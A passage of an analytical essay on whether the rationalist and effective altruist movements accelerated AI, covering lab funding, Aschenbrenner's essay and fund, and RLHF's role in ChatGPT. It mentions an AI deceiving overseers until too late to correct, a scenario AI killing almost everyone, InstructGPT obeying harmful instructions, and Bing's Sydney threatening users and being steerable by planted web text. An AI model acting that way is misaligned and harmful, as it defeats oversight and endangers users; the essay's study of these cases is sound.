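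In May 2021, Anthropic announced a first funding round of $124 million, led by Tallinn (Anthropic, 2021). AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) lists the other investors, including Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (a foundation with effective altruist ties) and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round in 2022. Anthropic named two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, among the other participants, along with Tallinn and the same foundation.

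Bankman-Fried's FTX invested in Anthropic later than the company's first investors, though people sometimes list him among them. Tallinn has corrected this, saying that FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares when Anthropic was "well on its way". His correction may understate the importance of the money. Anthropic had about 40 employees at the time, and FTX's purchase was four times everything the company had raised before. FTX provided 71% of the roughly $704 million raised in the two rounds.

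There are only claims about whether other investors would have stepped in, and most of them are Tallinn's. He says that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that without him the company would have raised an equivalent sum, perhaps at a better valuation. He also says the founders went to sympathetic investors because they did not want venture capitalists' interest in profit to shape their early strategy. He concedes that being able to point to such investors may have helped with recruitment.

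Tallinn has an interest in believing this, since the alternative is that he helped bring about something he fears. But other start-ups' fundraising partly supports his view. Cohere, which a former Google researcher had co-founded to sell language models, raised $125 million in February 2022, and Inflection, another new AI company, raised $225 million that spring, so ordinary investors could probably have matched Anthropic's first round. It was much rarer before ChatGPT for a firm with 40 staff and no product to raise half a billion dollars, so without FTX, Anthropic would probably have trained smaller models for a year or so.

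### What Altman's tribute proves

On 3 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Altman tweeted that in his opinion Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically any intellectual task a person can. Altman gave as reasons that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

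Critics of the movements quote the tweet as an admission from the other side, but it is better evidence for some of its claims than for others. Altman took no part in funding DeepMind in 2010, so his claim about that was secondhand, though Mallaby's history supports it. He does know why he helped to start OpenAI, but he was writing seven years later, to Yudkowsky, who had been publicly accusing people like Altman of endangering everyone alive. Crediting Yudkowsky with the acceleration teased him and also made OpenAI look like the heir to his ideas.

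"Critical" is also ambiguous. It could mean that OpenAI would not have existed without Yudkowsky, or that his arguments came up often when the founders discussed it. The 2015 emails fit the second meaning better. They mention Google and DeepMind repeatedly, and a founder who feared Google's control of AI had a reason to start a rival whether or not he had read Yudkowsky.

The comparison with "anyone else" is the weakest part of Altman's tweet. It ranks Yudkowsky above the people who made neural networks work, and a founder's gratitude is no evidence about what the rest of the field would have done. The tweet does support the more modest conclusion that Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, regards Yudkowsky as a real influence, and the record of Altman's reading in 2014 and 2015 makes that influence believable.

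### Would AI have come much later without them?

The movements sped AI up a great deal only if the companies depended on them, AI progress depended on the companies, and the gap left by the companies' absence would have lasted a long time.

The first step is most plausible for DeepMind. In 2010 very few investors would listen to a plan to build AGI, and Thiel supplied 70% of the money. But he stopped investing because DeepMind was too mainstream for him by late 2012, so it could probably have found other money by then. Losing him might therefore have delayed it by roughly two years at most, provided its founders had not given up in the meantime. The step is more doubtful for OpenAI, whose founders had money of their own and a rivalry to pursue. Anthropic would probably have existed without effective altruist investors, but it is hard to imagine the same company without its founders' connections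 to the movement.

Deep learning was already advancing when the second step began. Google started its deep-learning team, Google Brain, in 2011. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at Toronto entered a neural network in the main image-recognition contest and got 15.3% of the images wrong, against 26.2% for the next best entry. Google bought their company a few months later. Facebook opened its own AI laboratory in December 2013, and in 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. None of this depended on the rationalist or effective altruist movements. OpenAI also hired one of the two Toronto students, Ilya Sutskever, from Google, so some of his work at OpenAI replaced work he would have done at Google.

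DeepMind's direct contribution to language models was also modest at first. It concentrated on games and learning by trial and error, and around 2019 it underestimated how much could be gained just by making models larger. It probably did more to speed up AI by alarming Musk and Altman, and by beating a world champion at Go in 2016, ten years earlier than experts had expected and with 280 million people watching.

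OpenAI matters most here, because it committed to building much larger language models when Google would not. Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and four of Anthropic's seven founders worked on the 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. Google had the transformer, the chips and the staff, but its executives were reluctant to put much more money into language models after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and they treated the matter as an emergency only after ChatGPT came out.

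Google had also built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 and had not released it. Two of the researchers behind it left in frustration, and in September 2022 their start-up, Character.AI, opened a chatbot to the public, two months before ChatGPT. This suggests that a public chatbot boom was near even without OpenAI. But the evidence is weakened by the fact that everyone working on chatbots in 2022 had already seen what OpenAI's GPT-3 could do. Anthropic also had a similar chatbot in 2022, but it can't count as a substitute for OpenAI in a history without the movements.

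If effective altruism led Amodei to OpenAI, the movement might deserve some of the blame for GPT-3, but he might have pushed for larger models wherever he worked. He had noticed their benefits while working on speech recognition at Baidu in 2014, and he worked at Google before joining OpenAI. However, an established company might not have let him spend so much on them.

The third step is the length of the delay. One critic of Anthropic guesses that OpenAI brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years. Tallinn's view of his own investments implies almost no acceleration. Guesses about the movements' total effect on AI's timetable run from weeks to a couple of years. People can end up that far apart without disagreeing wildly on any one point, because the uncertainties multiply. The following numbers are invented to show how:

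| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the companies needed the movements | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Chance that an early AI boom needed the companies | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Delay to the boom without them | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| Share of that delay that reaches transformative AI | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Average acceleration | 10 days | 3 months | 18 months |

The fourth row is included because a later boom would have started with cheaper chips and better-known techniques, so it could have made up some of the lost time. The averages also combine very different possibilities. In the middle column, there is a 75% chance that the movements made no difference to the date and a 25% chance that they moved it by a whole year.

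The historical record doesn't establish any of these numbers, but it makes both ends of the range look unlikely. A delay of ten days is plausible only if Google or a similar company was about to make OpenAI's bet anyway, and in 2020 Google's executives were still declining to. A delay of eighteen months would mean the movements were nearly indispensable to companies whose founders were rich, ambitious and already afraid of one another. An effect of some months is the most reasonable guess, though the exact figure is very uncertain.

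### The defence of cautious founders

Most defenders of the companies accept that the movements helped to create them but argue that the alternatives were worse. Achiam (2023), an OpenAI employee writing just after the board had dismissed and then reinstated Altman, called Altman's record on safety "far from perfect" but much better than that of the likely alternatives. He disclosed a financial interest in the company, and said that in 2019 he had been a strong "no" on commercialising AI because he worried about how the incentives would change the company.

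Anthropic has the most developed version of the argument. Its leaders think powerful AI is coming whether or not cautious people build it. They also think much safety research requires access to the most advanced models, which cost more to train than charities can afford, so a safety-minded laboratory has to sell products. If those products succeed, the laboratory can show that careful practices are compatible with making money, which puts pressure on competitors to copy them. Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Such a company would also have more influence with governments than a critic with no models of its own.

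A related argument about individual researchers is that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on it, the people who remain will on average worry less, and their managers will hear fewer objections. On this view, refusing greatly changes who builds AI but only slightly changes when it arrives.

Tallinn also has a different defence for investing in AI companies. He spends the proceeds on AI safety, so he has more to give in futures where AI moves fast and the money is most needed. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on LessWrong, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans and expected that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about it. Tallinn accepts that signalling approval was a real drawback and says it gave him pause too, but he is not convinced that the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

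The defence depends heavily on who would have led the field otherwise. This is awkward for OpenAI, because the obvious alternative was Google, which had a chatbot but had not released it. Google may have been protecting its reputation and search business more than humanity, but in practice it was cautious. OpenAI released ChatGPT hastily, according to the LessWrong *Book review*, because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its own chatbot. Anthropic had in fact been holding its chatbot back, so its existence hurried a competitor even though it was acting cautiously itself. Five months after the release, Hassabis told Mallaby that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn" and that this was wartime.

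Hassabis had hoped to avoid such a race by gathering the best researchers in one project, somewhat like the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. OpenAI's founders didn't trust him with that much power and started a second project. Anthropic's founders later stopped trusting OpenAI and started a third. Each new group could say it was more careful than the last, but it also added a competitor. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. His reviewer is unconvinced, and notes that much of the book's own analysis suggests that Altman and Musk set off the race for reasons that seem to have nothing to do with China.

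DeepMind is the most plausible example of a company that made an existing developer more careful, because Google would have pursued AI anyway. Legg used to raise the dangers of AGI with job applicants to see how they reacted, and for years he led the company's technical AGI safety team. The formal protections are less impressive. Hodson reports that before the sale, DeepMind and Google signed an agreement that would give control of any AGI to an ethics board whose members they did not name. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, and Hassabis has since led Google's effort to compete with OpenAI.

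Anthropic's conduct has become harder to reconcile with the original case for the company. Moskovitz reportedly believed that it had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Some employees later said that this had been a general aim at the time, never a commitment. TechCrunch reported in 2023 that Anthropic had told investors it planned to build a model ten times as capable as any then available. The company went on to sell systems that write code and operate a computer on their own, which safety researchers a decade earlier would probably have warned against building quickly. The trust that Anthropic set up to protect its mission appointed Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, to the board and praised his experience of building a global company.

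Some insiders remain convinced. One employee who joined in 2021 says he wrote down in advance what would make him resign, including a serious or wilful breach of the company's safety policy, and that Anthropic has not done any of those things. However, Anthropic can rewrite the policy. It had once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported in February 2026 (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*) that it had dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in a close race, which is also when the argument for having a cautious company at the frontier most depends on that company behaving differently from the others.

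## Whether warnings about AI attract people who build it

Persuading people that AI could wipe out humanity requires first persuading them that it could become extremely powerful, and some of them will then want it for themselves. Altman and Musk both worried about AI before they started a company to build it, but founders are unusual people, and warnings about AI have since reached a much larger audience.

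### Attention hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) classifies the ways that spreading true information can cause harm, and two of its types are relevant to warnings about AI. An *idea hazard* exists when a general idea is enough to help someone do harm, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An *attention hazard* exists when an idea is already public but discussing it makes it stand out. Someone looking for a way to cause harm has many options to search through, and experts who publicly debate the worst ones shorten the search. Suppressing an idea can also backfire, because people infer that a secret must be valuable. Bostrom accepted that even the study of existential risk might do more harm than good, though he hoped it would not.

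Bostrom was mostly thinking of enemies. Warnings about AI usually attract people who mean well or want to make money, and these people only have to conclude that AI is more important than they had thought. Exaggerated warnings can attract them too, although Bostrom's definition covers only true information.

A reader who comes to believe that AI will be immensely powerful might try to build it before anyone else, invest in the companies building it, or try to restrain them. She can invest without any view about the danger, but her choice between building and restraint depends mostly on how much danger she thinks she would add by helping to build AI.

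Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company director scores finishing first at +10, a rival finishing first at −5 and a catastrophe at −100. If her company works at an ordinary pace, she sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and, if there is no catastrophe, a 20% chance of finishing first. If it races, she puts those chances at 12% and 50%. Racing then has an expected score of −9.8, against −11.8 for the ordinary pace, so she races despite the higher chance of catastrophe. If she thought racing raised that chance to 20%, its expected score would be −18 and she would hold back. A warning that AI is very dangerous whoever builds it therefore gives her little reason to stop unless it also persuades her that her rivals might stop.

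### The letter of 1939

People who worry that warnings about AI attract people who build it often think of a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard had persuaded Einstein to warn the American government that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. According to Physics World, the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, and Szilard later opposed using it.

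People concerned about AI have also treated Szilard as a model. Some had cited him as someone who foresaw a disruptive technology years ahead and successfully reduced its danger. Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to check whether that was true, and its *New report* (2015) introduced the researcher Katja Grace's case study for the institute. Szilard had tried secrecy first, patenting the nuclear chain reaction and assigning the patent to the British Admiralty so that it would stay secret. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked the historian how a patent was supposed to help, since patents usually make things more public.

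The comparison with AI is closest on the subject of rivals. Szilard feared a German bomb more than bombs in general, and anyone with those priorities will want to build one first. His fear turned out to be mistaken, because Germany gave up on building a bomb in time to use it in the war, while the Americans carried on. The letter was more an attention hazard than an idea hazard, since scientific journals had already reported the discovery of fission, and two scientists in Hamburg had written to the German war ministry about nuclear explosives in April 1939.

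That also suggests Szilard was partly replaceable. Roosevelt responded to the letter by setting up a committee with an initial budget of $6,000, and the American programme became large only after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The letter may have sped up the bomb less than is commonly assumed.

The comparison fails in other ways. Szilard and Einstein wrote privately to President Roosevelt and asked him to secure uranium and speed up experiments, so the Manhattan Project was roughly what they had asked for. Most people who warn publicly about AI ask for caution, and they can't choose who reads their warnings. AI companies also have paying customers, which the atomic bomb never had, and they would compete even without the warnings. Finishing first was clearly an advantage in 1945, partly because an atomic bomb could not act against its owner. According to the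 most alarming warnings, AI could, and building it first would not be an advantage.

### *Situational Awareness*

The closest modern equivalent is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published online in June 2024. He had co-founded Columbia University's effective altruism group and worked for Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. He then joined an OpenAI team researching how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking information, but he says the real reason was a memo he wrote criticising the company's security.

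He began by observing that AI systems had improved predictably as companies gave them more data and computing power. If that continued, he thought AI might match human researchers by about 2027 and then speed up its own development. He argued that the resulting superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage, so the United States had to build it before China and stop China from stealing the companies' secrets. He also presented an American lead as a safety measure, because a lead of a year or two would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage.

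Bostrom's paper contains a good objection to that last step. He suggested that a country may be unable to keep its weapons secret once they are more than about one generation ahead of its enemy's. If so, inventing weapons faster gets them to everyone sooner without widening the lead, and the leader would do better to advance as slowly as it can while staying ahead. Better security would partly answer this objection by slowing leaks, but only if it were in place before weapons development sped up.

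In *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, Goldman (2025) reports that technology founders and investors urgently shared Aschenbrenner's essay, that policymakers and national security officials passed it around, and that Ivanka Trump praised it. An expert on AI governance told her that Aschenbrenner had taken what was already common wisdom inside the leading AI companies and packaged it very well. Publicizing ideas that insiders already held is almost exactly what Bostrom meant by an attention hazard.

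There is decent evidence that the essay changed what some investors did. Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund of the same name alongside it, with early money from Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By October 2025 the fund managed over $1.5 billion. Graham Duncan, an experienced hedge fund investor who put his own money into the fund, told Goldman that he found the essay "provocative". He also said that a large technology fund held on to its shares during the sell-off of January 2025, when a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek frightened owners of AI shares, after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." These accounts come from people with a stake in Aschenbrenner's fund, and some of its backers already knew him, so they might have financed him without the essay.

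It is less clear that the money sped up AI. When a fund buys existing shares, it pays their previous owner, not the company. The company gains only if the higher share price makes it easier to raise money later. Still, the fund chose companies that might matter a good deal to AI's timetable. AI research depends heavily on electricity and computing power, and Fortune (2026) found that the fund's disclosed holdings favoured suppliers of these over developers of AI models.

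But the fund was later forced to sell shares, which probably undid much of whatever help it had given AI companies by bidding up their prices. According to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026), the fund grew to $45 billion and borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. When AI shares fell in July 2026, its lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell, which pushed prices down further. The investment firm Citadel bought most of its public holdings at more than 10% below the market price, leaving the fund with about $10 billion.

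The fund kept its Anthropic stake, which wallstreet-online's *Kurz vor dem Anthropic-IPO* puts at about $5 billion. The fund bought in during February 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at a little over $60 billion. At the prices Anthropic proposed for its stock market listing, the company was worth up to $1.4 trillion. If the stake grew in line with the company, the fund paid over $200 million for it. Even if all of that went to Anthropic, it was less than half of what FTX had paid, and Anthropic had many more willing investors by then.

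The essay's effect on governments may matter more, but the evidence for it is weaker. An Effective Altruism Forum writer, chanamessinger, was nervous about the fund when Aschenbrenner was starting it, but expected the essay's effect on governments to matter more. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, read the essay and thought some general would pick it up and decide that it required action. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Aschenbrenner's essay had made a similar argument five months earlier, but nobody has shown that the commissioners got the idea from him.

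Many AI safety researchers felt that Aschenbrenner had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch. A former strategist in the effective altruist community complained to Goldman that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sholto Douglas, a friend of Aschenbrenner's who works at Anthropic, sees Aschenbrenner's fund as a way for him to earn credibility in finance by betting on his own forecast.

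### Warnings against racing

Two widely read warnings of 2025 reached the opposite conclusion from similar forecasts. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a month-by-month scenario in which an American company automates its own research and China steals one of its models. In one ending, the Americans fear losing their lead and press on with an AI they have reason to distrust, and it kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down and survive. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, went further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international ban on building superintelligence. If the company director above believed the book's title, she would have no reason to race, because she would gain nothing by finishing first.

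But a reader can accept the danger and still reject the advice. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told Ross Douthat of the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read Kokotajlo's scenario, which warns against racing. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. He was still concerned about China after reading the warning, but he probably would have been anyway, so this doesn't show that the scenario made him keener to race.

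The book's effect on an audience is easier to measure. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a talk Soares gave at Harvard. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after the talk. Asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies continued largely unimpeded, they gave an average answer of 50.5% before and 56.9% after. Among the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

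Soares measured the effect of his own talk on people who had chosen to attend it, and some may have given the answers they thought he wanted. He had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. He also didn't ask what people intended to do. Someone who became more frightened might have responded by writing to a politician or by applying for a job at an AI company.

Investors reacted more strongly to a warning in September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and other company heads agreed. On the next trading day Nvidia fell 3%, Intel 6% and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, 11%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). The warning seems to have driven investors away, but they could have sold without believing that AI might cause extinction, because Amodei was proposing to slow the work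 that these companies supply and pay for. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026) also mentions the industry's growing debts and rising borrowing costs.

The fall didn't keep investors away from Amodei's company for long. Anthropic had planned to sell its shares at $70 to $78 in November, but it sold them at $83, and they closed at $91.88 on 27 November, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026).

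### The Gebru–Torres critique

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres think that the people who warn about AI and the people who build it share an ideology, and that the builders have not simply misread the warnings. They call this ideology TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these are older movements that hoped to use technology to improve human beings or spread them through space. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, is about how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Gebru and Torres think these ideas supplied much of the motivation.

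Gebru and Torres combine that causal claim with several moral ones. They trace the ideology to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and argue that racism, ableism and other eugenic attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. In their view the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of a system that is supposed to do everything.

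Each of these claims could be true even if the others were false. An AI company could harm poorly paid workers even if its founders had never heard of longtermism, and longtermism could have sped up AI even if it had no connection to eugenics. Where an idea came from is also weak evidence of how it affected AI's timetable.

DeepMind benefited from the Singularity Summit, which gives some support to the claim that warnings about AI attract people who build it. The claim explains the present race much less well, because companies can expect enormous revenues and governments fear one another. The ambition to build general machine intelligence is also older than rationalism or effective altruism. In 1955, the scientists who proposed the founding workshop of AI research hoped to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence.

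Another problem is that the bundle includes both people who want AGI as soon as possible and people who want governments to ban it. Shared beliefs about how much AI matters might explain why both groups care so much, but not why they want opposite things. Pirate Wires' *Robots are Racist*, a hostile opinion piece, objects that Gebru portrays men who have spent their careers warning about AGI as obsessed with building it. That is a fair complaint about these men's intentions, but it doesn't settle what effect they had. Yudkowsky wanted to prevent a catastrophe, but he helped DeepMind's founders meet Thiel.

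The two sides are closer on whether to build advanced AI than their language suggests. Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop trying to build all-purpose AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

### Opinions, careers and investment

Researchers have learned more about how warnings affect opinions than about how they affect behaviour. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with 10,800 people, some of whom read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Those readers became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports an American survey in which people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development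 or banning some advanced systems. The survey can't show that frightening people would make them support regulation, because distrust of companies may incline people towards both views.

Experts may be harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, recruited 111 people with machine learning experience and randomly assigned each person one of four texts. One was an extract from *Situational Awareness*, and another was a news article that avoided the subject of catastrophe. None of the texts changed beliefs by a statistically significant amount, but only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. One participant's main objection to the assigned text was that the United States was restricting AI while "enemy nations" overtook it. Someone who wants to build first would respond that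 way, but this is one comment, and Field does not report which text prompted it.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether warnings about AI make people more interested in working for AI companies or investing in them. Individual cases show that it can happen. Duncan read *Situational Awareness* and invested, and Gabriel Wu read *The Precipice* on his path to OpenAI. Without a comparison group, such cases can't show how many other readers decided to stay away.

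An ordinary survey would also probably miss the people who matter most. Suppose a warning makes one reader in 10,000 start an AI company or a large fund. If half of 10,800 participants read it, there is about a 58% chance that none of them would respond that way. The participants might all become somewhat keener on regulation, and researchers would then conclude that the warning encouraged restraint. A better study would randomly assign different warnings to computer science students or professional investors, and check a year later where they had applied for jobs or invested.

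## When safety research makes AI products better

Safety researchers can speed up AI by solving a problem that was keeping customers away. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-documented case. Researchers who feared losing control of AI developed it as a first step towards controlling much more powerful systems, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

### How RLHF works

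A language model such as GPT-3 learns to predict the next word in text from the internet, which often isn't what a user wants from it. When researchers showed GPT-3 a short program and asked what one of its lists was for, it produced four multiple-choice answers, as though it were continuing an exam paper. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tried to fix this with the help of about 40 contractors. Their method has three steps:

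1. Contractors write good responses to prompts, and researchers train GPT-3 to imitate them. This is *supervised fine-tuning*, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors rank several responses to the same prompt. Researchers use rankings for 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which response people will prefer.
3. GPT-3 responds to a set of 31,000 prompts and the reward model scores each response. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts GPT-3 so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

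The reward model gives each response a score, r, and training adjusts the scores until this formula fits the contractors' choices as closely as possible:

**probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))**

The formula predicts that people will prefer A to B 73% of the time if A scores 1 point higher, and 95% of the time if A scores 3 points higher. The finished reward model correctly predicted about 70% of the choices of contractors it had not learned from, which is close to the best possible result because the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Because the reward model makes mistakes, the third step also penalises GPT-3 for moving too far from the version that learned by imitation. Without this penalty, GPT-3 could drift towards odd responses that the reward model overrates.

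The contractors preferred the result, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the full GPT-3 with 175 billion. The additional training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues, on OpenAI's alignment team, concluded that more alignment work was a better investment than larger models for their customers' tasks.

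InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a text. But it usually followed harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3. RLHF had mainly made the model better at following instructions, which helped OpenAI's business more clearly than it helped safety.

### Why safety researchers wanted it

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge its actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. He expected this to have problems eventually, because people struggle to judge the consequences of complicated actions, and a deceptive system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He wanted to work on remedies,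 such as having AI systems help the human judges or debate each other in front of them.

Before 2017, though, most researchers Christiano talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements would be impractical, so they had little interest in remedies. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) largely answered that objection. Training with 5,000 judgements took about five hours of human labour, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage. Christiano had considered simulating the human judges, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real ones would be more convincing.

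That early work used simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano tried using a language model in mid-2017 and found the results unpromising. A team led by Geoffrey Irving completed the first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and Christiano's team then refined the method until it seemed ready for products. According to Christiano, a different OpenAI team, led by co-founder John Schulman, built ChatGPT. OpenAI released it as a free chatbot on 30 November 2022.

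### What ChatGPT was worth in weeks

In his defence, published about two months later, Christiano argued that RLHF still made little difference to AI companies' profits. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong disagreed in the comments. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and that these effects together were equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. He credited RLHF with at least half of that.

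Christiano found $10 billion implausible. If one product explained that much, he said, then GPT-3, the transformer, Google's decisions and everything else that mattered would together explain far more investment than there was. He asked Habryka how much was being invested in AI altogether. Habryka then worked through his estimate:

- Total AI investment in 2023 was about $200–500 billion, including spending inside large companies.
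- Investment varied from year to year by about half of that.
- About half of the variation depended on how well AI products did, so products could explain $50–125 billion.
- To be worth $10 billion, ChatGPT had to account for 8–20% of that amount, and Habryka thought it did.

A correction in the same discussion supports his case. When many independent influences push investment up or down, they partly cancel out. A hundred influences of $10 billion each would typically shift total investment by only $100 billion, so influences of $10 billion need not be rare.

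Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, and was happy to accept an estimated rise of 2–5%. He guessed that such a rise would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. Overall, he guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

He didn't show how he got from percentages to weeks, but a simple model gives similar numbers. Suppose AI investment doubles every year. A rise of 2% then puts investment about 10 days ahead of schedule, and a rise of 5% puts it about 26 days ahead. If half of AI progress depends on investment, AGI arrives 5 to 13 days sooner. If the rise lasts only one year, it adds 2–5% of a year's investment, or 7 to 18 days' worth, and AGI arrives 4 to 9 days sooner.

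Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it went directly towards AGI. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of 1 to 2 weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka's total was higher, at 8 to 16 weeks, because he also expected the investment to attract more investment and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. When analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by 50%.

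Another commenter doubted that companies could spend as much as Habryka supposed. If four large companies each invested $50 billion, each would have to find work for about 55,000 people at typical salaries and equipment costs. The commenter guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion in total. A smaller total makes ChatGPT more important. If the total was $100 billion, $10 billion was 10% of it, and the simple model gives about three and a half weeks.

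These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. If RLHF accounts for half the effect, its share of Habryka's range is four to eight weeks. Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. That fits his other guess that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

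### Whether RLHF made the difference

Habryka thought his disagreement with Christiano probably depended on whether ChatGPT would have done nearly as well with only supervised training on good conversations. Christiano thought it would. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and easy to use, and because most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. Habryka thought good training conversations would have been difficult to produce. He also thought a model trained on them would have been much harder to control, particularly to stop from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

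The InstructGPT experiment favours Habryka's view. Contractors preferred the RLHF model to one with only supervised fine-tuning about 73% of the time. But they were choosing the better of two answers, and a customer might have been satisfied with either.

OpenAI had also sold two models that allow a rougher comparison. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate responses that human reviewers had rated highly, and used full RLHF for text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the newer model was a real but modest improvement. Another commenter had tried talking with the older model and found it unimpressive, but thought ChatGPT was clearly better as soon as it came out. Neither observation establishes how much RLHF helped, because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models and the older one already depended on human ratings.

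Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, seemed to offer a better test when it insulted and threatened users in February 2023. Fortune (2023) reports that months before the launch, an earlier version had told a user in India, "You are irrelevant and doomed." The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had rushed an early version of GPT-4 through supervised training and skipped RLHF. Habryka concluded that the next best method after RLHF had produced an "economically unviable" product.

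Another commenter replied that Microsoft could have trained Sydney much better with supervised methods alone. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though both lacked RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, so users could influence it by publishing text for it to find. Microsoft later confirmed that Sydney ran on GPT-4, but press accounts conflict over whether Microsoft used RLHF before the launch. Calling Sydney "unviable" was also too strong, since Microsoft limited the length of conversations and kept the chatbot running.

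One commenter suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but does much more to prevent bad ones, which fits most of the evidence. If so, RLHF would be commercially important, because a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about its worst answers. So RLHF probably mattered more than Christiano said, but we can't tell from Sydney how long OpenAI would have needed to make a good enough chatbot without it.

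### The calculation with 2025 and 2026 spending

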